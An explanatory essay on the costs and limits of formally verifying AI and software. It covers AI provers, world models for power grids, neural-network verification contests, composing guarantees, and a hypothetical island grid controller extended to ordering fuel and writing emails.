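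The guarantee is narrow in two ways. First, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, it covers only programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor with a modelled version of Linux. Most phones and servers use other processors, so their owners would need new proofs. Second, a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. For example, a decompression library that turned every photograph into a grey square would pass unless one of its built-in checks compared the result with the original.

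But Anthropic's choice of property also made the project affordable. Every programmer agrees that a library shouldn't crash, so nobody had to discuss what users wanted from each of the 123 libraries. A company that verified grid controllers could look for similar properties that every customer would readily accept, such as never charging and discharging a battery at the same time.

### Who paid for cheaper proofs

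If "a few dollars" means about £3, the cost per line has fallen roughly 80-fold since seL4. Microsoft's figures suggest a threefold improvement before language models could help, leaving a further improvement of about 25-fold in the years since. This division is crude because it compares three different kinds of program, and because human-made tools also improved in those later years.

Sergey estimates a factor of four or five, and his estimate better isolates the AI's contribution because he compares the same job in the same language. The tools matter too. Tegmark reported success rates about three times as high in Dafny, whose solver automates much of the proof, as in Lean, though the tasks differed.

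The parts of the 2026 projects have very different origins:

| Part | Who paid for it or built it | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | Microsoft, later a non-profit organisation | Verifying software, then mathematics |
| Mathlib | Mostly volunteers | Mathematics |
| Rocq | Mainly French public research | Mathematics and programs |
| Aeneas and Charon, which translate Rust into Lean | Academic and corporate researchers | Verifying software |
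| ArkLib and CompPoly, libraries of cryptographic mathematics | The Verified zkEVM project, for the blockchain Ethereum | Protecting money on a blockchain |
| Fuzz tests | Google and open-source programmers | Finding bugs |
| Claude and Gemini | AI companies | General use |

Only the blockchain libraries clearly fit the niche argument, in which people with a lot to lose pay for tools that others can use. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) combine these libraries with the Rust translators and two commercial AI provers to verify production code. The blockchain libraries supplied the mathematical targets for the proofs. Most of the other tools came from researchers and volunteers, who had no paying customers. DARPA and other public funders also supported verification heavily, but they gave research grants rather than buying a product.

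People who wanted reliable software created the proof checker Lean, but people with other aims reduced the effort of using it, so it is hard to give either group all the credit. Microsoft developed Lean to check software, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* recounts, and mathematicians then adopted it. AI companies trained their models on mathematical proofs, and in November 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude to produce a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes start-ups and AI companies applying similar techniques to software.

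This is quite strong evidence for the general-progress view of proof search. Grid operators and hospitals had little to do with the 25-fold fall, which would probably have happened without them. AI companies still needed the older tools, though. Without a checker and a library for the language it writes proofs in, a model would have nothing to learn from, and nobody could trust its proofs.

### Models of computers and models of plants

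DeepMind and Anthropic also needed world models, in their case models of a computer. AI agents wrote much of DeepMind's. They could do this because chipmakers publish manuals that describe what each instruction does. If the model and the manual differ, an engineer can run the instruction on a real chip. The chip's behavior also doesn't change over time.

Physical plants come with no such manual. Serge Autexier, of the German research centre DFKI, says formal methods are rare in industry partly because of the cost of describing the system in a formal language. Control engineers face a similar expense even when they don't want a proof. They often repeat an estimate by the engineer M. A. Hussain (1999) that building the model accounts for 75% of the cost of an advanced control project. If this is still roughly true of an oil refinery, making the controller and its proof free would cut the project's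 cost by only a quarter.

Even an expensive model of a power grid can be wrong. In August 1996 the grid of western North America broke apart, and several million customers lost power. When engineers fed the events into their standard computer model, the simulated grid remained stable, although power on the real grid had swung back and forth more and more violently until the grid failed. Utilities then had to test individual generators to find out how they behaved, which can mean taking a power station out of service.

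Better sensors have made it much cheaper to correct models of power generators. Phasor measurement units record voltage and current many times a second, with precise times from satellites. Engineers can use recordings of ordinary disturbances to correct a generator's model without taking the generator offline. The US Department of Energy reported that this saved between $100,000 and $700,000 at the Columbia nuclear power station in Washington State. Public stimulus money and utilities paid for most of the sensors, because operators wanted to see what their grids were doing. This is a better example of the niche route than anything in software verification, since the industry that needed the models also paid to improve them. However, the recordings can't be used to improve models in unrelated fields, such as hospital care.

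For driving, the rules of motion are simple, and most of the expense lies in finding out how often rare things happen. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the required distance $m$ satisfies:

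$$e^{-1.09 \times 10^{-8}\, m} = 0.05, \qquad m \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If the company changes its software, it may have to start again. Simulation avoids this, but the company then needs evidence that the simulator reproduces rare events accurately.

### What learned simulators can guarantee

AI companies now train neural networks to generate realistic simulated environments directly. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in 2025, produces interactive scenes from a written description, and the self-driving company Waymo has adapted it to create situations its cars have rarely or never met, such as a tornado. This is a cheap way to look for failures. Engineers can learn from a failure even if the simulation isn't quite accurate, but they learn much less when the car avoids the tornado, because nobody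 has shown that real tornadoes behave like simulated ones.

Other learned models have been carefully tested against reality. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented GraphCast, which forecasts the world's weather for ten days in under a minute on a single chip. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. The network learned from decades of weather records that forecasters had reconstructed using physical models. Public agencies had already paid for this data, which is partly why GraphCast was cheap. An island with solar panels could use such a forecast.

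To get from a good forecast to a guarantee, the island company can measure the forecast's errors with a method called conformal prediction. Suppose it has a learned forecast of electricity demand. It takes $n$ five-minute intervals that it didn't use for training, and notes how far demand exceeded the forecast in each. For a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, it sorts these errors from smallest to largest and uses as its safety margin the one in position:

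$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Demand will then exceed the forecast plus the margin with probability at most $\alpha$, as long as future intervals are statistically similar to past ones. Nobody needs to understand the network for this to hold. But $k$ can't be larger than $n$, so the company needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ past intervals. For a failure rate of one in ten thousand, that means 9,999 intervals, or five weeks of records.

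A year has about 105,000 intervals, so the company is allowed ten or eleven failures annually. If the islanders want at most one failure in ten years, the company needs ten years of records. A better network makes the margin smaller and saves diesel, but the company still needs ten years of records. The statistical assumption is also doubtful for demand, because one cold evening affects many intervals in a row, and the assumption will fail altogether when the new hotel opens.

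An electrician could calculate a different sort of ceiling in an afternoon by adding up the ratings of the islanders' main fuses. That total holds in any weather and needs no records, but it would probably be so high that the network could hardly ever use the battery. The company could use the fuse total to guarantee the reserve and the learned forecast to decide when it's worth keeping more. So learned simulators can reduce the cost of guarantees about common events, which have plenty of data. Guarantees about rare disasters still depend mostly on physical limits that someone has to identify and check.

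AI may also reduce the work of building explicit models by writing them as programs. Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis tried this in 2024 with WorldCoder, an AI agent that explores a simple game-like world and writes a Python program to describe how it works. People can read such a program, and a verifier can use it more easily than a neural network's parameters. But the worlds were tiny, and an agent can't explore a national power grid in the same way because its experiments could cause blackouts.

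### Checking what the proof is about

Even when proofs are cheap to produce, people still have to read long specifications. If an expert can carefully check 50 lines of specification an hour, the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proof would take 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. A second reader would bring the total to 130 working days, or £65,000 at £500 a day. The reading speed is a guess, but the calculation shows why the audit can easily cost more than the proof search.

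AI can draft specifications, with mixed results so far. In 2025 tests on the Verina benchmark, the best general model wrote a complete and correct specification about half the time, far more often than it found a proof. But a bad specification, unlike a bad proof, can easily go unnoticed. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Farrell and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn plain-language requirements into formal ones for nine control systems from Lockheed Martin. Their method was 46.5% accurate, about the same as a conventional tool from NASA, and they concluded that people still had to watch for misread requirements. Newer models would surely do better, but engineers would still have to identify the wrong answers.

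Experts make such mistakes too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports three bugs in verified code from Cryspen, including an incorrect specification of how ML-KEM restores compressed numbers. Symbolic Software was in a bitter public dispute with Cryspen at the time, which gave it a motive to look for faults and describe them harshly, but auditors should be motivated to look for faults.

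Some errors lie outside the specification. The blog kirancodes.me describes a test of a verified version of zlib that uncovered a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. According to passages quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), the tester found no memory errors in the application's own code in 105 million runs, and both bugs he did find were in parts that the proofs didn't cover. Bugs in those parts can still crash a user's program even when the proofs are sound.

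Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, is sceptical of proofs after a similar experience. According to Inc. Russia, his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further flaws in the verified code. He also says a proof can't protect against faulty hardware or users' mistakes. Wilson sells an alternative to proofs, but the zlib case supports his point that buyers need tests as well as proofs. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, however, reports that a proof about blockchain software exposed an error that an ordinary review by Claude had missed. It also reports that a proof about a design can miss a bug when the program departs from the design.

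June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on seL4 before founding the verification company Proofcraft, fear that developers who let AI write the specifications will get a false sense of security. On the island, for example, an AI might define fifteen minutes of reserve at average demand (1 megawatt) when the islanders meant peak demand (2 megawatts). The proof would still succeed, but the battery could be empty after seven and a half minutes on the coldest evening of the year.

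### Keeping a guarantee up to date

Klein and colleagues found that the effort needed to change seL4 depended more on what the change affected than on its size. They took a day to design and add a system call that combined several existing ones, and less than a week to repair the proof. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and re-verification took about a person-year.

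A proof can stop working even when nobody has changed the program. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) returned to code he had verified seven years earlier and found that the latest version of the prover could not complete the proof. He expected the repair to take several days, which he never had, so he gave it to an AI agent. The agent could use the reasoning he had left in the code, including explanations of why it was correct. Such repairs suit AI well because the prover reports which steps have failed and accepts them once they are fixed.

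Audits are harder to speed up. Apple verified a cryptographic library, but Inc. Russia reports that Apple's engineers have to be cautious about updates because the audits take so long. A supplier in this position may keep an old program when a better one is available, and proof budgets don't account for this drawback of verification.

World models need the most careful upkeep. Ochem's prover reported an error when his proof failed, but a proof based on an outdated model of the grid will still pass. American reliability rules require owners of large generators to verify their models every ten years, and grid planners to compare the whole model with real events at least every two years. On a grid where households install solar panels every week, a lot can change in two years, so a company that guaranteed its controller's behaviour would have to pay for much more frequent checks.

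## Whether narrow tools carry over to open-ended systems

A supplier can afford more of this upkeep if it serves several products. The niche route depends on reuse on a larger scale, because its supporters hope that tools built for grid operators will one day help make general-purpose AI safe. Some parts of a verified system are much easier to reuse than others.

### What a supplier can take along

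Proof checkers are the easiest part to reuse, because a checker works the same way whether a proof is about batteries or prime numbers. Solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of constraints, are nearly as easy to reuse. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between tools that verify neural networks. The winning tool needs Gurobi, a commercial solver, for some of its tasks. Companies mostly buy Gurobi for jobs like planning deliveries and staff rotas, so customers with no interest in AI safety helped pay for a tool now used for AI safety. Supporters of the niche route hope for more such spillovers.

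Proof libraries are useful wherever their subject comes up again. Mathlib's number theory helps to verify encryption, which relies heavily on number theory, but it won't help much with a bioreactor.

Modelling languages tend to suit the problems of their first users. In 2021 the contest adopted VNN-LIB, a language for stating properties. It had no sines or cosines, which engineers need to describe alternating current, so researchers who entered a power-grid problem had to build the grid's equations into the neural network itself. A version released five years later, in 2026, can express nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks.

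The general form of a specification often carries over, but the details don't. One network in the contest estimates how long an aircraft part will last, and another estimates how many records a database search will return. Both have to be monotonic, meaning that moving an input in one direction must never move the output the wrong way. An engineer who has written one such rule can write the next one quickly. But the islanders chose fifteen minutes of backup power for their island, and a hospital has to choose its own number.

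World models carry over least. A hospital can reuse hardly anything from the island's model except perhaps the part about the backup generator.

Engineers who change jobs take their skills with them, sometimes to quite different products. Whether buyers' trust also carries over is harder to trace. An aviation regulator that has approved one verified network knows how to assess evidence from verification, but a medical regulator still has to learn. Nobody seems to have measured whether approval in one industry speeds up approval in another.

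### How far earlier proofs have spread

The Pentium that cost Intel $475 million worked out quotients two binary digits at a time. At each step, it looked up a digit $q$ between −2 and 2 in a table, and subtracted that multiple of the divisor $d$ from four times the remainder $r$:

$$r_{\text{next}} = 4r - qd$$

The method works as long as the remainder stays between $-\tfrac{2}{3}d$ and $\tfrac{2}{3}d$. If $r = 0.65d$, the correct digit is 2 and the next remainder is $0.6d$. By Intel's account, five entries in the table held 0 instead of 2. Using 0 here makes the next remainder $2.6d$, which is too large for later digits to correct. To rule out such errors, an engineer proves that if the remainder is within the limits before a step, it is still within them afterwards. The proof about the island's battery has the same form.

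In the mid-1990s, J Moore, Thomas Lynch and Matt Kaufmann proved that the division program of AMD's K5 chip was correct. Chipmakers went on to verify multiplication, square roots and much of the remaining arithmetic. John Harrison, who wrote the proof checker HOL Light, used it at Intel to verify calculations with decimals and later at Amazon to verify the large-number arithmetic behind encryption. The checker, many theorems about numbers and Harrison's own skills all carried over. That is about as much transfer as can be expected, but it was only from one kind of arithmetic to another.

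Chipmakers still check most of a processor by simulation. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, in which a program extracts secret data by measuring how long a processor takes to fetch data from memory. The official instruction specifications did not cover such timing, so even a perfect proof that a processor followed them would not have stopped the attacks.

Verified encryption code has reached far more people. In 2017 the Firefox browser began using verified code written by researchers at Microsoft and the French institute Inria. Google's Chrome uses arithmetic code from Fiat Cryptography, a project at MIT, and the Linux kernel and the Python language also include verified code. Users didn't have to do anything, because the new code did the same job as the old and ran about as fast.

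Andres Erbsen and colleagues at MIT also found a way to avoid repeating the proof. Many encryption standards do their arithmetic relative to a particular prime number, and programmers used to write new code by hand for each prime. The MIT team verified a program that generates the code, so they can run it for a new prime without writing a new proof. A company could similarly verify a program that generates a gatekeeper from an island's peak demand and required minutes of backup, though someone would still have to find out the peak demand for each island.

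Verification spread more slowly outside the arithmetic. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 let attackers read a server's memory because OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, didn't check a length stated in a message. The encryption was not at fault. In 2016 researchers at Microsoft, Inria and elsewhere set out to verify everything a secure web connection needs. Their encryption and message-checking code went into products, but no major browser adopted the complete replacement.

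A more recent case is Axiom's AI prover. According to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), it learned from mathematical proofs and got a perfect score on the Putnam, a difficult American student competition. Axiom then reported high scores on a standard test of code verification, and AI researchers called this transfer learning. This is weak evidence of how much carried over, because the claim is Axiom's own and the newspaper doesn't name the test or give the score.

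The figures Logical Intelligence published for another rival, Harmonic, are more informative. Harmonic's prover also began with mathematics, and it did much better on the short programs of the Verina benchmark than on tasks from real software. If those figures are fair, mathematical skill carries over very well to exercises and less well to programs that people use. Mathematical skill also doesn't supply the theorem to prove, which for software is a statement of what the code should do. "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct," the computer scientist Bogdan Vasilescu told The Indian Express.

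### Why a neural network is harder to verify than a program

A developer who wants a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system could try to prove something about the model itself, check only what the model produces, or combine many narrow guarantees into a broad one. The first option is the most ambitious, and tools for verifying code are of limited help with it.

Programmers write each part of a program for a purpose, and a verifier can use that. Once it has proved that one function sorts a list, it can rely on that result when checking the rest of the program. A trained network consists of a great many multiplications and additions with simple switches in between, and none of its parts has a stated purpose. The most common switch, called a ReLU, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

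Suppose a tiny network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1. It feeds $x$ to one ReLU and $-x$ to another, and adds the results. The output is $|x|$, so it never exceeds 1. A fast verifier that tracks only ranges would compute that each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 1.5. If the verifier handles positive and negative inputs separately, it can prove the limit of 1, because one ReLU is zero in each case.

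Every ReLU that might be on or off can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good tools rule out huge groups of cases at once, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. The tools that work on large networks are therefore usually incomplete, which means they may fail to prove a true property, though they never certify a false one unless they have bugs.

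It is also hard to specify what a network should do. A specification for sorting covers every possible list, but nobody can write down the set of all pictures of a stop sign. Researchers often settle for robustness, meaning that the network gives a particular photograph the same label when its pixels change slightly. Robustness doesn't show that the label was right, and a result for one photograph doesn't cover other photographs.

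### From collision avoidance to language models

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified rules for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xu uses 45 small neural networks, each with five inputs such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished. The 2026 contest allows 116 seconds for each check.

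The contest also includes much larger networks, but the properties change as the networks grow:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | The drone's motion is stable throughout part of a region |
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays safe from every certified state within set bounds |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label |
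| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice follows ten rules over ranges of positions and speeds |
| Image classifiers built as transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Power-flow predictor | 4,000–680,000 | Voltages, power flows and generators stay near their limits after small changes in demand |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

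Guaranteed-safe AI mostly needs proofs that cover every state the system might be in, which is the kind the tools produce for the small controllers. These networks have at most a few thousand parameters and two to six state variables. VGG16 is far larger, but each proof about it covers only inputs close to one image. The number of parameters in a verified network is therefore a poor measure of how close researchers are to verifying a general model.

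The power-flow predictor is the closest to the island's needs. It predicts how to meet demand at the lowest cost, and the tools check whether its predictions violate the grid's limits by more than a small tolerance. The tools check slight variations on one pattern of demand known to have a workable solution, but a grid operator would want a result for every pattern that could occur. Ladner and colleagues also note that these variations don't exactly match physical laws.

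Within these limits, the tools do well. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 tasks on the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But the researchers who propose the tasks choose ones that tools have some chance of solving in the time allowed, and a deliberately simple tool solved 46%. The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. A year later, there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks.

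The runner-up in 2026 is good evidence that general AI progress reduces the work needed for verification. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code. It solved 3,108 tasks, while nnenum, an older tool from the same university, solved 1,378 but entered about half as many benchmarks. Bak is an expert who helped found the field's contest reports, so a beginner with the same agent might not have done as well.

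A user also has to trust the tools, because the contest doesn't yet require proof certificates. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues would like to require proofs eventually. Until then, a verified network offers weaker evidence than a program whose proof Lean has checked.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but this usually makes it less accurate. One network in the contest sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets 83.5% of them right. The verifier can certify 66% as both correct and robust to changes of up to 2/255. When the permitted change is four times as large, accuracy falls to 57% and the certified share to 35%. Ordinary networks can get more than 95% of the same photographs right, but without such guarantees.

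The contest tests a network mostly on its own, but a controller's decisions affect its next inputs. If the island's network drains the battery now, it starts the next step with less charge. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition for such closed loops, in which tools have to track the network and the physical system together. Small errors in the estimated ranges can accumulate from step to step, so a tool that handles a single decision may still fail on a whole night of decisions.

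The gap is much wider for language models. In the sentence classifier, an existing language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small network that classifies these lists. Researchers rewrite a sentence in several ways, treat each version's list as a point, and draw a box around the points. The proof covers everything inside the box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside it.

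In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked on a complete language model, GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. They changed the numbers that represent the words by 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word or word fragment. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover changes to the words themselves. It also depends on an error estimate, which they calculated from samples and doubled for safety. On a 355-million-parameter version, they could certify 41% of cases, at about 45 minutes each, although a search for failures suggested that up to 91% might be robust.

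OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had about 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest version of GPT-2. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless predicts that researchers will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. This may well happen, since verification methods have improved a lot since 2017, but someone would still have to state those properties formally.

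### Checking only what the model produces

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by checking the model's output instead of verifying the model. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee demonstrated this for ordinary software. Their operating system accepted small programs from untrusted sources only if each came with a proof that it wouldn't touch forbidden memory. The computation needed for the check depended on the program and its proof, and it didn't matter who had written them or how.

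The same is true of Claude's proof about zlib. Better models make this approach more useful but are themselves harder to verify.

Software can also check plans. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues asked GPT-4 for plans to rearrange toy blocks. A program tested each plan against the rules and returned any errors to GPT-4, for up to 15 attempts. GPT-4 found a valid plan in 82% of cases, but in only about 10% when the researchers disguised the same puzzle with unfamiliar words, even though the checker was equally reliable. Newer models plan much better and can use the same checker.

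A valid plan can still fail if its rules are wrong, though. For example, a robot might drop a block that, under the rules, it can always hold. Someone also has to state each problem formally first, as with Omohundro's proposal for an AI that accepts only formal problems, and this is hard for advice, negotiation and teaching.

### Joining guarantees from different domains

If a single world model of everything is too ambitious, engineers might be able to model grids, hospitals and supply chains separately and join the models later. ARIA has funded mathematical work on this. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) starts from a method that pairs each part of a system with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour.

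In the simplest version, a part has a current state $s$ and receives an input $i$. The engineer chooses a condition $\varphi$ that describes safe states, an assumption $\alpha$ about inputs and a guarantee $\gamma$ about outputs, and proves two statements:

$$\varphi(s) \text{ and } \alpha(i) \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(s_{\text{next}}), \qquad \varphi(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma(\text{output})$$

The island's battery is in a safe state when it holds at least 0.5 megawatt-hours. Its guarantee is that it can supply fifteen minutes of backup power, assuming that demand stays under 2 megawatts and the generator starts when called. The generator's guarantee is that it will start, assuming it has fuel.

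To join the parts, engineers have to show that each part's assumption follows from the other parts' guarantees and the engineers' assumptions about the outside world, but they don't have to redo the proofs for the individual parts. The generator's electric starter can even draw on the same battery, so that each part relies on the other. Because each guarantee about the present depends only on the part's present state, the argument can proceed one step at a time without being circular.

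The method is less straightforward when parts disturb each other to varying degrees. Suppose that $V_1$ measures the disturbance in the island's voltage, $V_2$ measures the disturbance in the charger of an electric ferry, and both are zero when everything is calm. These are Lyapunov functions, and each would fall steadily if the other were zero. The constant $c$ is the strength of the connection between them:

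$$\frac{dV_1}{dt} \le -V_1 + cV_2, \qquad \frac{dV_2}{dt} \le -V_2 + cV_1$$

Adding the two gives a limit on the total disturbance $W = V_1 + V_2$:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} \le -(1-c)\,W$$

If $c = 0.5$, the total always falls, at half the speed of the separate parts, so the two guarantees combine. If $c = 1.5$, each part still settles by itself, but together they can make each other worse until something fails. Capucci and Myers say the parts need "enough slack", meaning that the connection must not fully cancel their tendency to settle. They focus on the abstract algebra and leave practical software for later, so their work explains how to combine guarantees but doesn't show how often real ones will have enough slack.

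The parts also need a common description of what passes between them. *Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) calls this description a mediator. In Dalrymple's example of a lockdown that changes electricity demand, the epidemic model and the grid model would both refer to demand. If the epidemic model uses daily averages and the grid model uses five-minute peaks, the epidemic model's guarantee may not satisfy the grid model's assumption, even though both models are correct.

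The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of models. Ten models have 45 pairs, and a hundred have 4,950. Most pairs may not affect each other much, but someone has to check, since an omitted influence can invalidate the combined result.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) joins separately trained neural controllers in sequence. Each controller has to reach a target while avoiding danger, despite random disturbances. Each also comes with a function whose value starts at no more than 1, is expected to fall as the system moves, and is at least $\lambda$ wherever there is danger. The probability of reaching danger is then at most $1/\lambda$, so $\lambda = 100$ limits it to 1%.

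If each controller has at least a 99% probability of succeeding from every place where the previous one might finish, a sequence of twenty succeeds with a probability of at least $0.99^{20}$, about 82%. For 99% overall, each controller needs about 99.95%. Žikelić and colleagues reduced this problem by proving a tighter bound on each controller's probability of success, but they tested their method on a simulated journey through nine rooms. The method needs a known model of the system's motion and a bounded set of possible states.

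Joining models therefore looks promising for connected machines, where engineers can list the wires and pipes between them. It could extend verified AI well beyond a single grid controller. It is less promising for an office assistant, because a message can connect almost any two parts of the world.

### The grid controller becomes an assistant

Suppose the island utility asks its supplier to make the system also order diesel and spare parts and answer customers' emails. The utility still wants its fifteen minutes of reserve.

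Ordering diesel turns out to be quite similar to managing the battery. The generator burns about 13,000 litres a day at full load. The utility wants at least one day's fuel in the tank at all times, deliveries take up to ten days, and the system checks the tank once a day. In the worst case, eleven days pass between the last check that found enough fuel and the delivery. The system must therefore order when the tank holds less than:

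$$13{,}000 + 11 \times 13{,}000 = 156{,}000 \text{ litres}$$

If each delivery brings at least 143,000 litres, the same kind of step-by-step proof shows the tank never falls below the minimum. The proof checker and the generator model can be reused, and a gatekeeper can restrict orders to approved suppliers and a monthly budget. But the ten-day limit is a new kind of assumption. It depends on a contract and the weather at sea, and the controller's supplier has no records of either.

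Emails can break the battery's guarantee even if its specification stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect of the AI system that is relevant to the specification, and an email can affect demand. Suppose the engineers have adopted the night-time demand limit of 0.8 megawatts, which lets the network run the battery down to 0.57 megawatt-hours. A customer asks about cheaper rates, and the assistant emails all 1,000 homes to say that electricity is half price after midnight. If 700 of them switch on 2 kilowatts at once, demand reaches 1.4 megawatts. Five minutes later, the battery holds about 0.45 megawatt-hours, less than the guaranteed 0.5.

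The night-time limit fails because the engineers collected their records before the assistant existed. The old limit of 2 megawatts still holds after this email, because it already allows for every home drawing 2 kilowatts at once. But if the assistant emails a mechanic to ask for the generator to be serviced on the wrong evening, the generator won't start when needed, and the proof no longer applies.

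The supplier can verify some emails. For example, a notice of a planned power cut could use a fixed template, with dates and times from the verified schedule and recipients from the customer list, all of which the gatekeeper can check before the notice goes out. The gatekeeper can't confirm that a freely written reply is accurate, or predict what a thousand people will do after reading it.

| Part | Ordering diesel | Writing emails |
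|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Reusable | Reusable for templates |
| World model | Fuel use carries over; delivery times are new | Customer list carries over; no reliable model of how readers will react |
| Specification | New, but easy to state as limits on fuel, money and suppliers | New; covers recipients and facts in templates, but not the meaning of free text |
| Gatekeeper | Same design with new rules | Same design for templates; human review for the rest |
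| Backup | Cancel the order, if the supplier still allows it | None once someone has read the email |
| Buyer's trust | Partly earned by the battery controller | Has to come from tests and experience |

The utility might also want a single upper limit on the yearly chance of a serious failure for the whole assistant. If that chance is at most 0.1% for the grid controller and 0.5% for the orders, it is at most 0.6% for the two together, provided that each figure covers the effects of the other feature. No such limit exists for freely written emails, so the supplier can't give one for a system that includes them.

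A sensible supplier would probably separate the features again. An ordinary language model could write the emails without access to the controls, and the mechanic would need the control room's permission before shutting down the generator. The gatekeeper would go back to assuming 2 megawatts at all hours. The utility could keep its guarantee and its email assistant but would burn more diesel, because the network could no longer run the battery below 0.67 megawatt-hours at night.
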